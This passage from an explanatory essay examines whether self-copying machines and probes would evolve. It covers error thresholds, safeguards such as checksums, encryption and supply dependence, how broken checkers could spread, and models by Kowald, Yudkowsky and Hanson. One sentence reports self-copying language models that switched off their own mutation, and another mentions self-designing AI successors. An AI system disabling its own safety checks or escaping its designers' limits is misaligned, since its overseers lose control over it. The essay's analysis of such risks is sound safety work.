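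Few real populations fit the assumptions behind the simple version of Eigen's calculation above. The calculation assumes that copying errors are independent, the population is unlimited, and lines don't exchange instructions. The simple version also assumes that one blueprint is best, the rest are as good as one another, every symbol matters, and altered blueprints can still reproduce.

A blueprint can be longer than the limit if some of its symbols don't matter. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* concerns RNA molecules, where many different sequences fold into the same working shape. Selection has to preserve the shape, which a molecule can keep through many changes of sequence. A machine could likewise tolerate changes to comments or unused instructions in its blueprint. If a third of the billion bits made no difference, selection would have to preserve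 only 667 million, which is under the limit of 690 million.

Variants also differ in how well they withstand errors. Suppose a fast machine builds three offspring, of which 40 percent work, while a slow one builds two, of which 80 percent work. The fast machine leaves 1.2 working offspring on average and the slow one leaves 1.6, so the slow one outcompetes the fast one. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, calls this "survival of the flattest". He cites an experiment in which Comas, Moya and González-Candelas consistently saw this effect in self-copying programs at high error rates, in populations of only 250. Some predictions of Eigen's theory therefore hold even in finite populations.

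The sharpest dispute is about lethal errors. Wilke argued that the error threshold disappears once some errors are lethal, as many are in viruses. He reasoned that dead mutants cannot compete with the best variant, so a few copies of it always remain in an unlimited population. He relied on a proof by Wagner and Krall, which assumed that the possible variants lie along a line and that each can mutate only into its neighbours.

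Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2007) objected in *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants* that a real genome can change at any position, and at several at once. When they allowed for this, high lethality produced an error threshold even in a case that had none without lethal mutants. In one calculation, the threshold disappeared only if nearly every mutant died. They also found that selection failed to preserve the best variant at error rates far below that of random copying, whether or not mutants died. Their model is closer to a machine's blueprint, where one round of copying can change several bits anywhere among a billion.

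### Mutational meltdown

Eigen's model keeps the population size constant, so a population above the threshold loses its best blueprint but cannot die out, whereas real machines could. Suppose every error is fatal and each machine builds two offspring before wearing out. With a billion-bit blueprint and an error rate of 10⁻⁹, only 37 percent of offspring work, so each machine leaves 0.74 working offspring on average. A hundred machines become 74, then 54, and after fifteen generations about one is left. If the parents keep working, as Ellery and Eiben plan, the population still grows.

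Slightly harmful errors are a slower danger, because machines that carry them go on reproducing. Suppose each copy gains an average of 0.1 such errors, and each error cuts a machine's number of offspring by 2 percent. In the standard model of this process, the share of machines with no harmful errors settles at e^(−0.1/0.02), or about 0.7 percent. That is nearly 11,000 machines in a population of 1.6 million, but only about seven in a population of a thousand, and a few accidents could destroy all seven.

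After that, every remaining machine has at least one harmful error, and a new error is very unlikely to reverse an old one. The machines with a single error are now the best available, and chance can eliminate them in turn. Biologists call this Muller's ratchet, because each loss is hard to undo. It becomes mutational meltdown when the errors also shrink the population. A smaller population has fewer good machines, so it loses them sooner, gains more errors and shrinks again. Wilke notes that meltdown doesn't require Eigen's special assumptions. It can happen whenever the population is small enough, the error rate is high enough, or the population's survival depends enough on how well its members reproduce.

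Self-copying machines would be most exposed to inherited errors at the start, when there are few of them, or where small groups are isolated from one another. They have an advantage over organisms, though, because someone can archive the original blueprint and reload it.

### Would errors stop interstellar probes?

Probes that copy themselves from star to star would form small, isolated groups, far from any archive. Kowald argues that errors would accumulate until every lineage died out, and that this could explain why nobody has found an alien probe in our solar system. His title mentions Ceres because it is the largest object in the asteroid belt, where he thinks a probe would probably land for materials. NASA's Dawn spacecraft had visited Ceres and found no sign of one.

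In his model, a 5 percent loss of function per generation stops the copying after 45 generations, although the blueprint stays perfect. This is a broader kind of bodily inheritance than Phoenix's arm, because a poorly made probe makes poor probes even if no particular fault recurs.

Kowald assumes that stars are 5 light years apart and that the probes travel at one percent of the speed of light, so each flight takes 500 years. The probes spread 100 light years from home in 29,000 years, but take another 114,000 years to spread the next 100, and they never get past 225 light years. Without the errors, they would reach that distance in 45,000 years. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so even if many civilisations sent out probes, each civilisation's probes could stay within a small sphere and never reach us.

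A probe can easily correct errors in its blueprint. If it stores three copies of each bit and goes by the majority, a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per copy becomes about a three-in-a-million chance of getting the bit wrong. This method can't fix badly cut gears, however. The probe has to measure its parts and remake the bad ones, using tools that may be faulty themselves.

Faulty tools can still make better ones. Machinists can make very flat metal plates without starting with a flat one. They compare three plates in pairs and scrape off the high spots until each plate matches both of the others, which is possible only if all three are flat. A probe with a perfect blueprint and a method like this could recover some of the quality its parent had lost.

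A small change to Kowald's formula shows how little it would need to recover. Let each probe make up a share *c* of the function it has lost relative to the original design, before the usual 5 percent loss. If *S* is the share of the original function that a probe has, the next generation has:

0.95 × [S + c(1 − S)]

With no recovery, *c* is 0 and the model is the same as Kowald's. If each probe recovers 10 percent of the shortfall, the decline stops at about 66 percent of the original function. Building a copy then takes about 770 years, compared with 500 at the start, and the probes could cross the galaxy in roughly 25 million years. Even a 1 percent recovery would keep the lineage going, although each copy would take about 7,000 years.

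Kowald expects builders to choose faster copying over the accuracy needed to last. Even if a civilisation abolished ageing, he reasons, its members would live only about a thousand years before disease or an accident killed them, while probes would take 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away. Very low accuracy would also slow copying, because the badly made machinery would work poorly, so the fastest design would have intermediate accuracy, which he expects to be too low for the design to last.

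Kowald draws this trade-off as a curve without numbers, and his conclusion depends on where the curve's lowest point falls. If recovering a few percent of the lost quality is enough, skipping that recovery may save very little time. His conclusion also depends on every civilisation making the same choice, since one durable design could fill the galaxy.

His model also leaves out selection. All his probes decline at the same rate, but real ones would vary. A line that lost 3 percent per generation would last for about 76 generations, while one that lost 7 percent would last for about 32. If the difference came from the blueprint, the more accurate line would outlast the other, and any further improvement in accuracy would make it last longer still. Selection would not save a population if every line declined too fast for a better one to appear. But errors common enough to wear the probes out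 might also be common enough to produce variation that selection could act on.

*A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) suggests that the real limits are the ageing of materials and the difficulty of making every part from local ores, including electrical insulation and the packaging of computer chips. It also raises the question of whether any material could survive a journey of 10,000 years or more. Kowald's probes fly for only 500 years at a time, which makes ageing less of a problem. But even an accurate blueprint would not let a probe replace its insulation if it could not make the material.

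## Whether machines can be designed not to evolve

Engineers can choose how a machine copies its blueprint, whereas living things inherited their copying machinery. Engineers could prevent copying errors, stop later generations from inheriting them, or ensure that no altered machine works. Any one of these would make one of the argument's first three premises false. Freitas and Merkle call a self-copying machine "inherently safe" if it is designed so that it cannot survive mutation or evolve, and if it does not compete with living things for resources. They think the law should prohibit every other kind.

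### Repairing the blueprint

One of the simplest error-correcting codes that Ellery and Eiben mention is the Hamming (7,4) code, which turns every four bits of data into a seven-bit word. The data go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and check bits go in positions 1, 2 and 4. Each check bit makes the number of 1s even in one group of positions:

| Check bit | Positions in its group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
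| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

If the data are 1011, the word is 0110011. If copying flips the sixth bit, the word becomes 0110001. The groups for check bits 2 and 4 then each have an odd number of 1s. Since 2 + 4 = 6, the error is in the sixth bit, and the machine flips it back.

The code fails when two errors occur in the same word. If the sixth and seventh bits both flip, only the first group is odd, so the machine wrongly flips the first bit. The result, 1110000, passes every check, but its data bits are now 1000.

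Such double errors are rare. The Hamming code lengthens a billion-bit blueprint to 1.75 billion bits, but at 10⁻⁹ errors per bit it leaves an uncorrected error only about once in 190 million copies. In Ellery and Eiben's plan for 1.6 million lunar machines, the chance of even one uncorrected error would be less than 1 percent.

This calculation, like the earlier ones, assumes that errors are independent. For errors that come in bursts, Ellery and Eiben are particularly interested in Reed–Solomon codes, which group bits into symbols and count a damaged symbol as one error however many of its bits are wrong. The spacecraft standard they cite adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data, which is enough to repair any 16 damaged symbols. Engineers can also apply one code on top of another and, with enough memory, make the error rate as low as they like.

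### Stopping machines whose blueprints have changed

A checksum is a short number calculated from the whole blueprint. It needs fewer extra bits than a correcting code because it only has to reveal that something has changed. In the design that Freitas and Merkle describe, a machine recalculates the checksum and compares it with the correct value. If the two differ, the machine stops building, marks itself for disposal or destroys itself. A 32-bit checksum would miss about one random change in four billion.

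The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, proposed a stricter method in guidelines published in 2000. Any device that carries enough information to build another should encrypt that information so that "any replication error will randomize its blueprint". The parent copies the encrypted text to its offspring without decoding it, and the offspring decodes it when it is ready to build. If copying has flipped one bit, the decoded text is noise and the offspring builds nothing.

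In an ordinary blueprint, an error might lengthen an arm by a millimetre. Encryption can turn such mild errors into fatal ones, so that selection has no slightly different machines to act on. To meet the guideline, the encryption would have to make every part of the decoded blueprint depend on every bit of the encrypted one. Some common ciphers don't do this because they combine the text with a stream of random-looking bits, so a flipped bit in the encrypted text flips just one bit in the decoded text. Others scramble only a short block around the error.

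The machine must also never re-encrypt its decoded blueprint for its offspring, because any error in the decoded version would then become part of a valid encrypted one. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* points out that encryption also does nothing about prion-like faults.

### Keeping the blueprint out of the machine

A machine that carries no blueprint cannot pass on an altered one. Freitas and Merkle describe a broadcast architecture, in which a central computer holds the instructions and transmits them one at a time to machines that only carry them out. By 1992 Merkle had reduced these machines to what he called "gutless wonders", barely able to interpret an instruction such as moving an arm one nanometre to the left. The design resembles a cell, where the nucleus sends instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes.

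An error in transmission can spoil whatever the machines are building at the time, and an error in the central copy can spoil everything they build from then on, but neither gives one line of machines an inherited advantage over another. To become independent, a machine would need to record the whole broadcast, store it and replay it to its offspring, and a single error is very unlikely to supply all those abilities. However, the machines need a transmitter within range. That suits a factory or a tank of microscopic devices, but a probe near another star would wait years for each message.

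In 1989, Merkle also recommended that designers leave out sex, the exchange of instructions between machines. If one line of machines acquires a better drill and another a better arm, exchanging instructions can bring both into one machine. Without exchange, one line has to make both changes itself. Freitas and Merkle extend the advice to any transfer of instructions between different kinds of machine. Ellery and Eiben would let their machines receive messages but not send them, mainly so that they could not pool their computing power. Forbidding exchange can slow evolution, but a line can still accumulate changes one after another.

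### Limiting generations and materials

A generation limit leaves machines able to evolve but gives selection little time to act. If machines are limited to 13 generations and a variant that makes 10 percent more copies than the rest appears in the third, its share of the population would grow only about 2.6-fold.

The counter that enforces the limit has to change in every generation, so a checksum or cipher that covered it would register each new count as an error. The counter therefore needs separate protection, such as the majority vote among copies that Ellery and Eiben propose. They suggest perhaps five copies, like the Space Shuttle's five computers, so that at least three would have to fail in the same way to give a wrong count. A fixed termination date, which the Foresight Institute suggests, avoids this problem because it is the same for every generation, but each machine then needs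 a reliable clock.

Designers can also make reproduction depend on a material that only people supply, an approach Freitas and Merkle call the vitamin architecture. Ellery and Eiben's lunar machine would need salt from Earth, because sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon. Without salt, it could not make silicone plastics, clear glass or some of the magnets for its motors. It would also need tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from a mining centre at the lunar south pole. If people withheld either supply, even machines that had escaped every check on their blueprints could not reproduce.

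Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that this safeguard depends on location, because the salt supply would give no control over machines on Mars. A shortage would also select for machines that waste less salt. The chemical process recycles sodium and chlorine, so a machine that lost less of them could build more offspring from the same delivery. Evolving a machine that needed no salt would be much harder, because so many different parts depend on salt.

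The surest way to prevent evolution is to build every machine in one central plant. Ellery and Eiben reject this as impractical because it gives up exponential growth, the main attraction of self-copying. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, argues that less would be lost, because a factory of specialised microscopic machines could make almost any mechanical device even if none of them could copy itself. He adds that a machine removed from the factory would be inert.

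### Brittle designs

Engineered machines might not evolve even without safeguards, because they lack evolvability, the capacity of a design to produce altered copies that still work and sometimes work better. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, has argued this about self-copying systems made of molecular machinery.

Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* reproduces a summary in which Drexler argues that an evolving system must regularly tolerate small, uncoordinated changes and remain competitive after each one. A designed system doesn't have to, because an engineer can use an intermediate design as an idea even if it would never work. The finished design may therefore be so brittle that any single error would stop it from working. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, Drexler concludes that building a replicator capable of evolution would be "a distinct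 and challenging goal".

Widening a pipe from a quarter of an inch to half an inch shows the difficulty, because its fittings, valves and supports must change too. If each has its own entry in the blueprint, ten separate mutations might have to happen together. The Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution* replies that this depends on how the blueprint describes the machine, regardless of how mechanical its body is. If the blueprint gives the diameter once, and the machine calculates the other sizes from it, a single mutation widens the whole system.

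Engineers often write designs to be easy to revise, which may also make them easier to improve through selection. Freitas and Merkle recommend blueprints that describe the finished parts instead of the steps for building them. Changing an early building step can reshape the whole machine, while changing a late one can make a fine adjustment, and this range of effects helps evolution. They also advise against blueprints that can grow longer.

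A reader's comment on Futurismic's page also objects that people judge organisms and machines by different standards. An organism counts as working if it survives and reproduces, but a machine counts as working only if it does its job perfectly. Only survival and reproduction matter for evolution. A mining machine that stops delivering ore is broken to its owners, but it may copy itself faster than before.

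Designers could partly test for brittleness. At a million simulations a second, a computer could test every one-bit change to a billion-bit blueprint in about 17 minutes, but testing all of the roughly 500 million billion two-bit changes would take some 16,000 years. Actual tests would be slower, because simulating a whole factory would take far longer than a millionth of a second.

### Can self-copying programs evolve?

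Software provides some evidence on how common brittleness is. In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) cite computer viruses as replicators that seem unable to evolve. They investigated the question in Avida, a software world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Each program is a string of instructions from a set of 26. Most Avida experiments begin with a handwritten program, so its ability to evolve might reflect its author's choices.

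LaBar and colleagues looked for replicators that nobody had designed. They generated a billion random programs at each of three lengths and tested whether each could divide within a set time. Many divided into two programs that could not reproduce, so the researchers counted a program as a replicator only if its offspring could also reproduce. They found 6 replicators with 8 instructions, 58 with 15 and 106 with 30.

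They then let each replicator evolve for 1,000 generations in populations of 3,600, repeating the experiment ten times. Most of the replicators more than doubled their fitness by copying themselves faster. About five of the 170 (roughly 3 percent) did not, and LaBar and colleagues call these "evolutionary sterile".

They report no measured feature that distinguished the sterile programs from the rest. They do explain that a replicator could be unable to evolve if every possible mutation stopped it from copying itself. But their definition of sterility depends on the size of the improvement, so a program that was already close to the fastest possible version could count as sterile even if some mutations left it able to copy itself.

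A second experiment rewarded the 15-instruction programs for performing any of nine logical operations. Each of the 58 random replicators evolved at least one operation in at least one of its ten runs of 10,000 generations. The handwritten program did worst, evolving no operations in nine of its runs and two in the tenth. This fits the idea that designed replicators are less evolvable, but it concerns only one design. Avida also tolerates random changes unusually well, because its programs can run with their instructions in almost any order, whereas a random change to ordinary software often makes it crash.

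The experiments also revealed a source of variation that accurate hardware would not remove. Even with mutation turned off, the random replicators with 15 or 30 instructions did not copy themselves exactly, because their own instructions changed the copy, usually by making it shorter.

### When the checker breaks

A checksum is useful only if the part that checks it works, and the machine builds that part itself. Freitas and Merkle report Peter Silcox's warning about machines that copy themselves by inspecting their own bodies. He warned that if a random change disabled the part that prevented evolution, that machine's descendants could reproduce without restraint.

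In a machine with a separate blueprint, the same failure requires a coincidence. If every machine checks its blueprint before building, the failure could happen as follows.

1. A machine leaves its parent with a defective checker that approves everything. Its parent's blueprint is correct, so this defect alone would disappear in the next generation.
2. The same machine receives a faulty copy of the blueprint, with an error in the section that describes the checker. A working checker would stop the machine, but this one lets it build.
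3. The machine builds its offspring from the altered blueprint, so they too have checkers that do not work.
4. The line now inherits this error and any later ones that leave it able to reproduce.

Suppose, for illustration, that one checker in 10,000 has such a defect, and that one blueprint in 10,000 contains an error that disables the checker but leaves the machine able to copy itself. One machine in 100 million would then have both faults. In the lunar plan, the chance of this happening at all is less than 2 percent. But if the population stayed at 1.6 million and replaced itself every generation, it would happen about once every 60 generations.

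Freitas and Merkle propose spreading the controls throughout the machine, so that offspring without them do not work. Encryption already has this advantage, because a machine that cannot decode its blueprint has no instructions, whereas a machine can skip a checksum and keep building. To escape encryption, a lineage would need both an unencrypted blueprint and a constructor that used it without trying to decode it.

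### Would selection favour broken checkers?

Once a line with a broken checker exists, its success depends on how the checker handled errors before it broke. Suppose a billion-bit blueprint averages one error per copy, a third of errors make no difference and the rest are fatal, and each machine builds two offspring and then wears out.

| Type of checker | Average offspring that can reproduce |
|---|---|
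| Repairs the blueprint | 2.00 |
| Stops any machine whose blueprint has changed | 0.74 |
| Broken | 1.03 |

A machine that loses a checker that repairs errors has its fitness almost halved, so selection would remove its descendants. But if the checker stops altered machines from reproducing, losing it raises fitness by about 40 percent, because machines with harmless errors can then reproduce. Selection would therefore favour machines in which the kind of checksum that Freitas and Merkle describe is broken. Designers could avoid this by having the parent check each copy of the blueprint before building the body, and copy it again if it finds an error. The parent would lose only a little time, and its fitness would stay close to 2.

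Selection tends to favour accurate copying because most mutations that have any effect are harmful. But the benefit shrinks as copying improves. At 10⁻¹² errors per bit, a billion-bit blueprint has about one error per thousand copies, so further repair can save at most about one offspring in a thousand. If that repair slows copying by more than 0.1 percent, machines that lose it will leave more offspring.

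Drift sets another limit, which biologists call the drift barrier. In a population of *N* machines, chance usually outweighs any advantage smaller than about 1/*N*, so 1.6 million machines could not reliably preserve an improvement worth less than about six extra offspring in ten million. Engineers can make the first machine more accurate than either limit allows, but selection will not keep its descendants that accurate. The decline could be very slow, however. A line with a 0.1 percent advantage would take about 14,000 generations to grow from one machine to half the population.

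A broken checker can by chance spread faster, because the machines that inherit it make more errors of every kind, including the rare helpful ones. If machines do not exchange instructions, a helpful mutation stays with the broken checker, and both spread together. Bacteria with faulty DNA repair have taken over laboratory populations in this way. Forbidding exchange therefore makes helpful mutations harder to combine, but also harder to separate from a broken checker. But in experiments with self-copying language models, described later, some populations switched mutation off.

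### Slowing evolution or ending it

Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that error correction may only slow evolution. If a population grows past its generation limit, they write, copying errors will eventually appear. With the Hamming code, an uncorrected error occurs about once in 190 million copies. A population that starts with one machine and triples every generation would make that many copies by the eighteenth generation, five generations after the lunar plan ends. Because the growth is exponential, making the copying a thousand times more accurate would delay the first expected error by only about six generations.

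Extra accuracy takes few additional resources in a project of fixed size. Ellery and Eiben say that the error rate falls exponentially as the resources used for error correction grow linearly. If engineers know that a project will stop after a few million copies, they can make even one inherited blueprint error very unlikely. They can't do this for a population that never stops growing, because any error rate above zero will eventually produce errors.

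Freitas and Merkle define inherently safe machines as incapable of evolving, but the many extra safeguards they propose would make malfunctions arbitrarily unlikely but not impossible. Jacobstein also concedes that no technology is absolutely safe. He adds that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most built-in controls, so even a reliable safeguard protects only against accidents.

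Ellery and Eiben are especially sceptical of letting machines evolve while trying to steer the process. They argue that partial control is more dangerous than none, because it offers "an illusion of control where there is none". The danger must come from owners who trust a partly effective safeguard and take risks they would otherwise avoid, since the safeguard does not itself make a machine more likely to evolve. Owners could easily overestimate their protection by counting safeguards that share a weakness as if they were independent. For example, a single error in the blueprint's description of the checker could disable every checker built from it. By contrast, an error that disables the generation counter still leaves a machine needing salt.

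## What makes one variant outcompete the others

The third premise is that some altered machines leave more copies than the rest, and the fourth is that this continues for many generations. Both depend on quantities, because a better variant can still vanish by chance or spread so slowly that the ore runs out before it makes a difference.

### How a machine could gain

Fitness counts only offspring that can themselves reproduce, so a machine that builds ten copies with dead batteries has a fitness of zero. For a machine that lives by gathering metal:

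fitness = (metal gathered per day × days of working life ÷ metal needed per copy) × share of copies that work

Suppose an ordinary machine gathers 1 kilogram a day for 100 days, each copy takes 40 kilograms, and 80 percent of the copies work. It builds 2.5 copies on average, of which 2 work. A mutation could improve on this in several ways:

| Change | Fitness |
|---|---|
| None | 2.00 |
| Gathers 10 percent more metal per day | 2.20 |
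| Needs 20 percent less metal per copy | 2.50 |
| Works for 120 days | 2.40 |
| 90 percent of its copies work | 2.25 |
| Takes another machine apart and recovers 20 kilograms | 2.40 |

A machine can also gain by failing to stop. If the owners send a halt signal after 50 days, every machine that receives it ends up with a fitness of 1, while one with a broken receiver still has 2.

Most gains have a drawback. If the lighter copies wear out after 75 days instead of 100, their fitness is 1.9, and using less metal was a net loss. Timing also matters. A machine that builds two offspring in 10 days and then wears out will outcompete one that builds three in 20 days, because after 60 days the first has 64 descendants and the second has 27. A fair comparison therefore has to cover the same stretch of time.

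*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) applies the idea of fitness to AI systems that design their own successors. In its model, a program's fitness is the amount of computing power people allocate to its descendants. People therefore control which programs multiply, but not what successors a program designs.

### The Price equation

An equation named after George Price, who published it in the early 1970s, gives the change in a population's average from one generation to the next. It works for any trait that can be written as a number:

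change in average trait = Cov(w, z) + E[w(z′ − z)]

Here *z* is a machine's value for the trait, and *w* is its relative fitness, or its fitness divided by the population's average. The first term, the covariance, is large when machines vary widely in both the trait and fitness, and the two are strongly correlated. In the second term, *z′* is the average trait value among a machine's offspring. This term averages the difference between offspring and parent over all parents, weighting each parent by its number of offspring.

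Suppose 10 percent of machines carry a variant that gives them 3 percent more offspring. Let *z* be 1 for those machines and 0 for the others, so that the average of *z* is the variant's share. If an ordinary machine has a fitness of 1, the population's average fitness is 1.003. The variant's share in the next generation is 0.103 / 1.003, or about 10.27 percent, a rise of about 0.27 percentage points.

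That change assumes perfect inheritance, so it comes from the first term alone. If 1 percent of the variant's offspring lose the trait through copying errors, the second term subtracts 0.10 points and the share rises by only 0.17 points. If 5 percent lose it, the share falls by 0.24 points, even though machines with the variant still have more offspring than the others.

The first term also depends on how common the variant is. With the same 3 percent advantage, a variant carried by one machine in a thousand gains only 0.003 percentage points in a generation, while one carried by half the machines gains 0.74. New variants spread slowly at first because they are always rare.

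Because *w* is relative, a variant gains no advantage over the others by producing a benefit that they all share. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* gives the example of a gene that saves its whole species from extinction. The gene's share of the population stays the same, because those without it benefit equally. Likewise, a machine variant that opened a rich vein of ore to all its neighbours would not increase its share.

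When the trait is fitness itself and offspring inherit it exactly, the equation reduces to a result the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness. Variance is never negative, so average fitness can't fall. It stops rising when all the machines are equally fit, and then selection can't continue without new mutations.

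Harris shows that average fitness need not rise when there is mutation. Harmful mutations lower it, and the successors an AI system designs could differ enormously from the system after a single generation. Harris therefore measures long-run success with a "lineage exponent", roughly the average factor by which a line of descent multiplies per generation over a very long time. Suppose one program leaves three successors, but those successors and all their descendants leave only one each. Another program and all its descendants leave two each. The first line is larger after one generation, with three programs against two, but smaller after two, with three against four. Its long-run factor is 1, compared with 2 for the second line.

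### The chance and the time needed

A variant that starts as a single machine can easily disappear. In a population of steady size, the average machine leaves one working offspring, and a machine with a 3 percent advantage leaves 1.03. If the actual numbers vary at random around that average, more than a third of such machines leave none. Yudkowsky gives the standard approximation in an earlier essay, *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*. If *s* is the advantage, the chance that a single new mutation eventually takes over is:

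2s

A mutation that gives a 3 percent advantage has a 6 percent chance of succeeding each time it appears, so it would have to appear about 17 times, on average, before it succeeded.

In accurately copied machines, that could take a very long time. Among 1.6 million machines with 10⁻⁹ errors per bit, a particular bit flips about once every 600 generations. If that flip gave a 3 percent advantage, it would take around 10,000 generations to occur in a machine whose descendants took over. At 10⁻¹⁵ errors per bit, the wait would be a million times longer. The wait for the first useful mutation would be shorter if many different mutations could help.

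Once a variant has escaped early loss, the average number of generations it needs to take over a population of *N* is:

2 ln(N) / s

With a 3 percent advantage, a variant takes 768 generations to spread through 100,000 machines and 875 to spread through 500,000. About half of that time is spent growing from one machine to half the population, and the rest is spent replacing the remaining competitors. The size of the advantage matters much more than the size of the population. With a 1 percent advantage, spreading through a million machines takes 2,763 generations. For microscopic devices that copy themselves every 1,000 seconds, 768 generations take about nine days, while for factories that each need a year to build a successor, they take 768 years.

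In a fast-growing population, a new variant has a much better than 6 percent chance of surviving. If machines leave an average of two working offspring, with random variation, about 80 percent of new lines survive indefinitely, whether or not their mutations are useful. But fast growth leaves little time for selection to change how common each variant is. A population that doubles every generation grows from one machine to more than a million in 20 generations. In that time, a variant with a 3 percent advantage increases its share by a factor of about 1.8 at most.

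### Yudkowsky's argument about nanodevices

*No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* opens with a prediction by Perry Metzger that natural selection will continue into the indefinite future. Metzger argued that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics, and that getting rid of it would be like getting rid of gravity. Yudkowsky replies that the useful question is how much selection pressure there is. For evolution to build complex adaptations, he requires all of the following:

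- things that replicate;
- substantial differences in their characteristics;
- substantial differences in how much they reproduce;
- a lasting correlation between the characteristics and reproduction;
- characteristics that pass accurately down many generations;
- frequent births that replace a significant part of the breeding population;
- many repetitions, with all of these conditions still in place.

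A summary of the post in *[SEQ RERUN] No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* adds a continuing source of new variation to the original list, where it was only implicit. Fisher's result shows why it belongs on the list.

Yudkowsky thinks that advanced nanodevices could easily copy themselves accurately for thousands of generations but would fail other conditions for evolution. If their blueprints were encrypted, the only heritable errors would be prion-like faults, and he doubts that these would affect copying speed much. He imagines an ordinary device that copies itself in 1,000 seconds and a faulty one that needs one atom fewer, so it takes 999.99999 seconds. The fault might correlate perfectly with copying speed, but the Price equation uses covariance, which also depends on the size of the differences, and here the difference is only one part in a hundred million.

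Suppose each device weighs 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, about as much as a bacterium, and the devices can use the whole Earth as material.

1. The Earth weighs about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, enough for 6 × 10³⁹ devices.
2. One device reaches that number in about 132 doublings.
3. At 1,000 seconds each, the doublings take about 37 hours.
4. In 37 hours, the faster variant completes about 1.3 millionths of a doubling more than the ordinary one, so it gains roughly one part in a million.

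If half the devices had the fault at the start, 50.00002 percent would have it at the end.

This result depends heavily on how small the advantage is. Suppose instead that a mutation cut the copying time to 900 seconds. If it appeared when there were about a thousand devices, its descendants would make up about 90 percent of the total when the Earth ran out, but less than three in a million if it appeared among a billion. A mutation with a large advantage can therefore take over even in a short burst of growth if it arises early. Yudkowsky's conclusion holds only if the encryption prevents mutations with advantages that large.

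### After the material runs out

When all the material is in use, a new machine can be built only from the atoms of an old one. Selection then depends on turnover, the rate at which machines die or are replaced. Yudkowsky suggests counting generations by the share of the population that is newly created. If a tenth of the machines are replaced each year, one generation takes ten years.

His devices would have hardly any turnover. Diamond is much more stable than protein, so they would need to rebuild parts of themselves only after something like an asteroid impact. Less than one generation might pass before the Sun died, whereas the device with the 999.99999-second cycle would need about 18 billion generations to take over, by the formula above.

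If the machines were less durable, lasting only a year each, and the survivors recycled the dead ones, the population would go through a generation every year without new material. In a population of 1.6 million, a variant with a 3 percent advantage would take over in about 950 years. Limited resources would no longer stop selection, since a machine could gain by being better at salvage.

Turnover favours selection only if the new machines are offspring of the surviving ones. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post compares nanodevices to gut bacteria, where a steady supply of fresh microbes helps flush out old mutant strains. Owners could flush out mutant machines in the same way by adding new ones built from the archived blueprint. If these replaced a random 5 percent of the population each generation, a variant with a 3 percent advantage would become rarer, because 1.03 × 0.95 is less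 than 1.

### A single mutation that removes a brake

In another comment under the post, a reader accepts that Yudkowsky's conditions for complex adaptations may be necessary, but objects that evolution can have serious results without any new complexity. The reader's example is a nanobot whose offspring inherit a broken shut-off circuit. Like lunar machines with a corrupted generation limit, they keep multiplying after the others have stopped.

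This takes only one step of selection, and the advantage is far greater than 3 percent. Suppose a million nanobots have shut down and one still copies itself every 1,000 seconds. Its descendants outnumber the rest after 20 doublings, in less than six hours. The formula for slow takeover in a steady population doesn't apply, because the competitors have stopped reproducing.

Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, considers how often limits on copying would fail by comparing runaway space probes with cancer, in which cells escape the body's limits on division. Exploring the galaxy would take about 100 billion copying events, roughly one per star, while a human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime. If copying a probe were as risky as dividing a cell, the chance of a runaway in the whole galaxy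 would be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer. Wiley expects engineers to reduce the risk much further, because evolution produced the body's defences without foresight.

The comparison is reassuring only if the probes have a well-designed shut-off mechanism. A cell usually needs several separate mutations to become cancerous, whereas one mutation might disable a simple shut-off circuit. Wiley's count also stops when each star has a probe, but a population that replaced lost probes would keep copying, and the cumulative risk would keep rising. A tumour normally dies with its patient, while runaway probes could continue for as long as they found material.

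### The fastest colonists

The 37-hour calculation assumed that every device always had fresh material beside it. In a solid, growing mass, the devices inside would touch only other devices, so most of the growth would happen at the surface. Position would then matter as much as copying speed, because devices at the edge would reach new material first.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, studies this kind of competition in space. Colonists launch "seeds", which travel to "oases" such as stars, build colonies and launch more seeds. Whoever arrives first keeps the oasis. Hanson assumes that colonists vary in their strategies, or can change them, that no central authority controls them, and that the process lasts long enough for selection to determine which colonists are at the front.

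1. Suppose each colony at the front leaves more than one successful successor.
2. A colony could then leave sooner, launch fewer seeds and still replace itself.
3. Its descendants would reach the next oases first and get ahead of the others.
4. This can continue until the colonies at the front only just replace themselves. On average, one seed from each colony survives to found another, and no faster strategy can keep itself going.

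Suppose seeds fly 10 light years between colonies at a tenth of the speed of light, so each flight takes 100 years. Patient colonists grow for 100 years before they launch a thousand seeds, while hasty ones grow for 50 years and launch twenty. After 3,000 years, the patient colonists have spread 150 light years from home and the hasty ones 200. The patient colonists launch far more seeds, but those that arrive at occupied stars cannot reproduce and so add nothing to fitness.

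Hanson also finds that making seeds tougher gives a large advantage. Suppose dust and radiation destroy all but one in a trillion seeds during a flight. If the risk per light year is halved, one in a million survives, and if it is halved again, one in a thousand does. A thousand of the toughest seeds would then yield as many survivors, on average, as a trillion ordinary ones.

None of this requires a new complex adaptation. If the fastest strategy exists among the first colonists, selection at the front can make it common even if it starts out very rare. The result applies less to the regions behind the front. Hanson expects few colonists to stay there, and expects those who do to hurry after the front, leaving large amounts of material unused.

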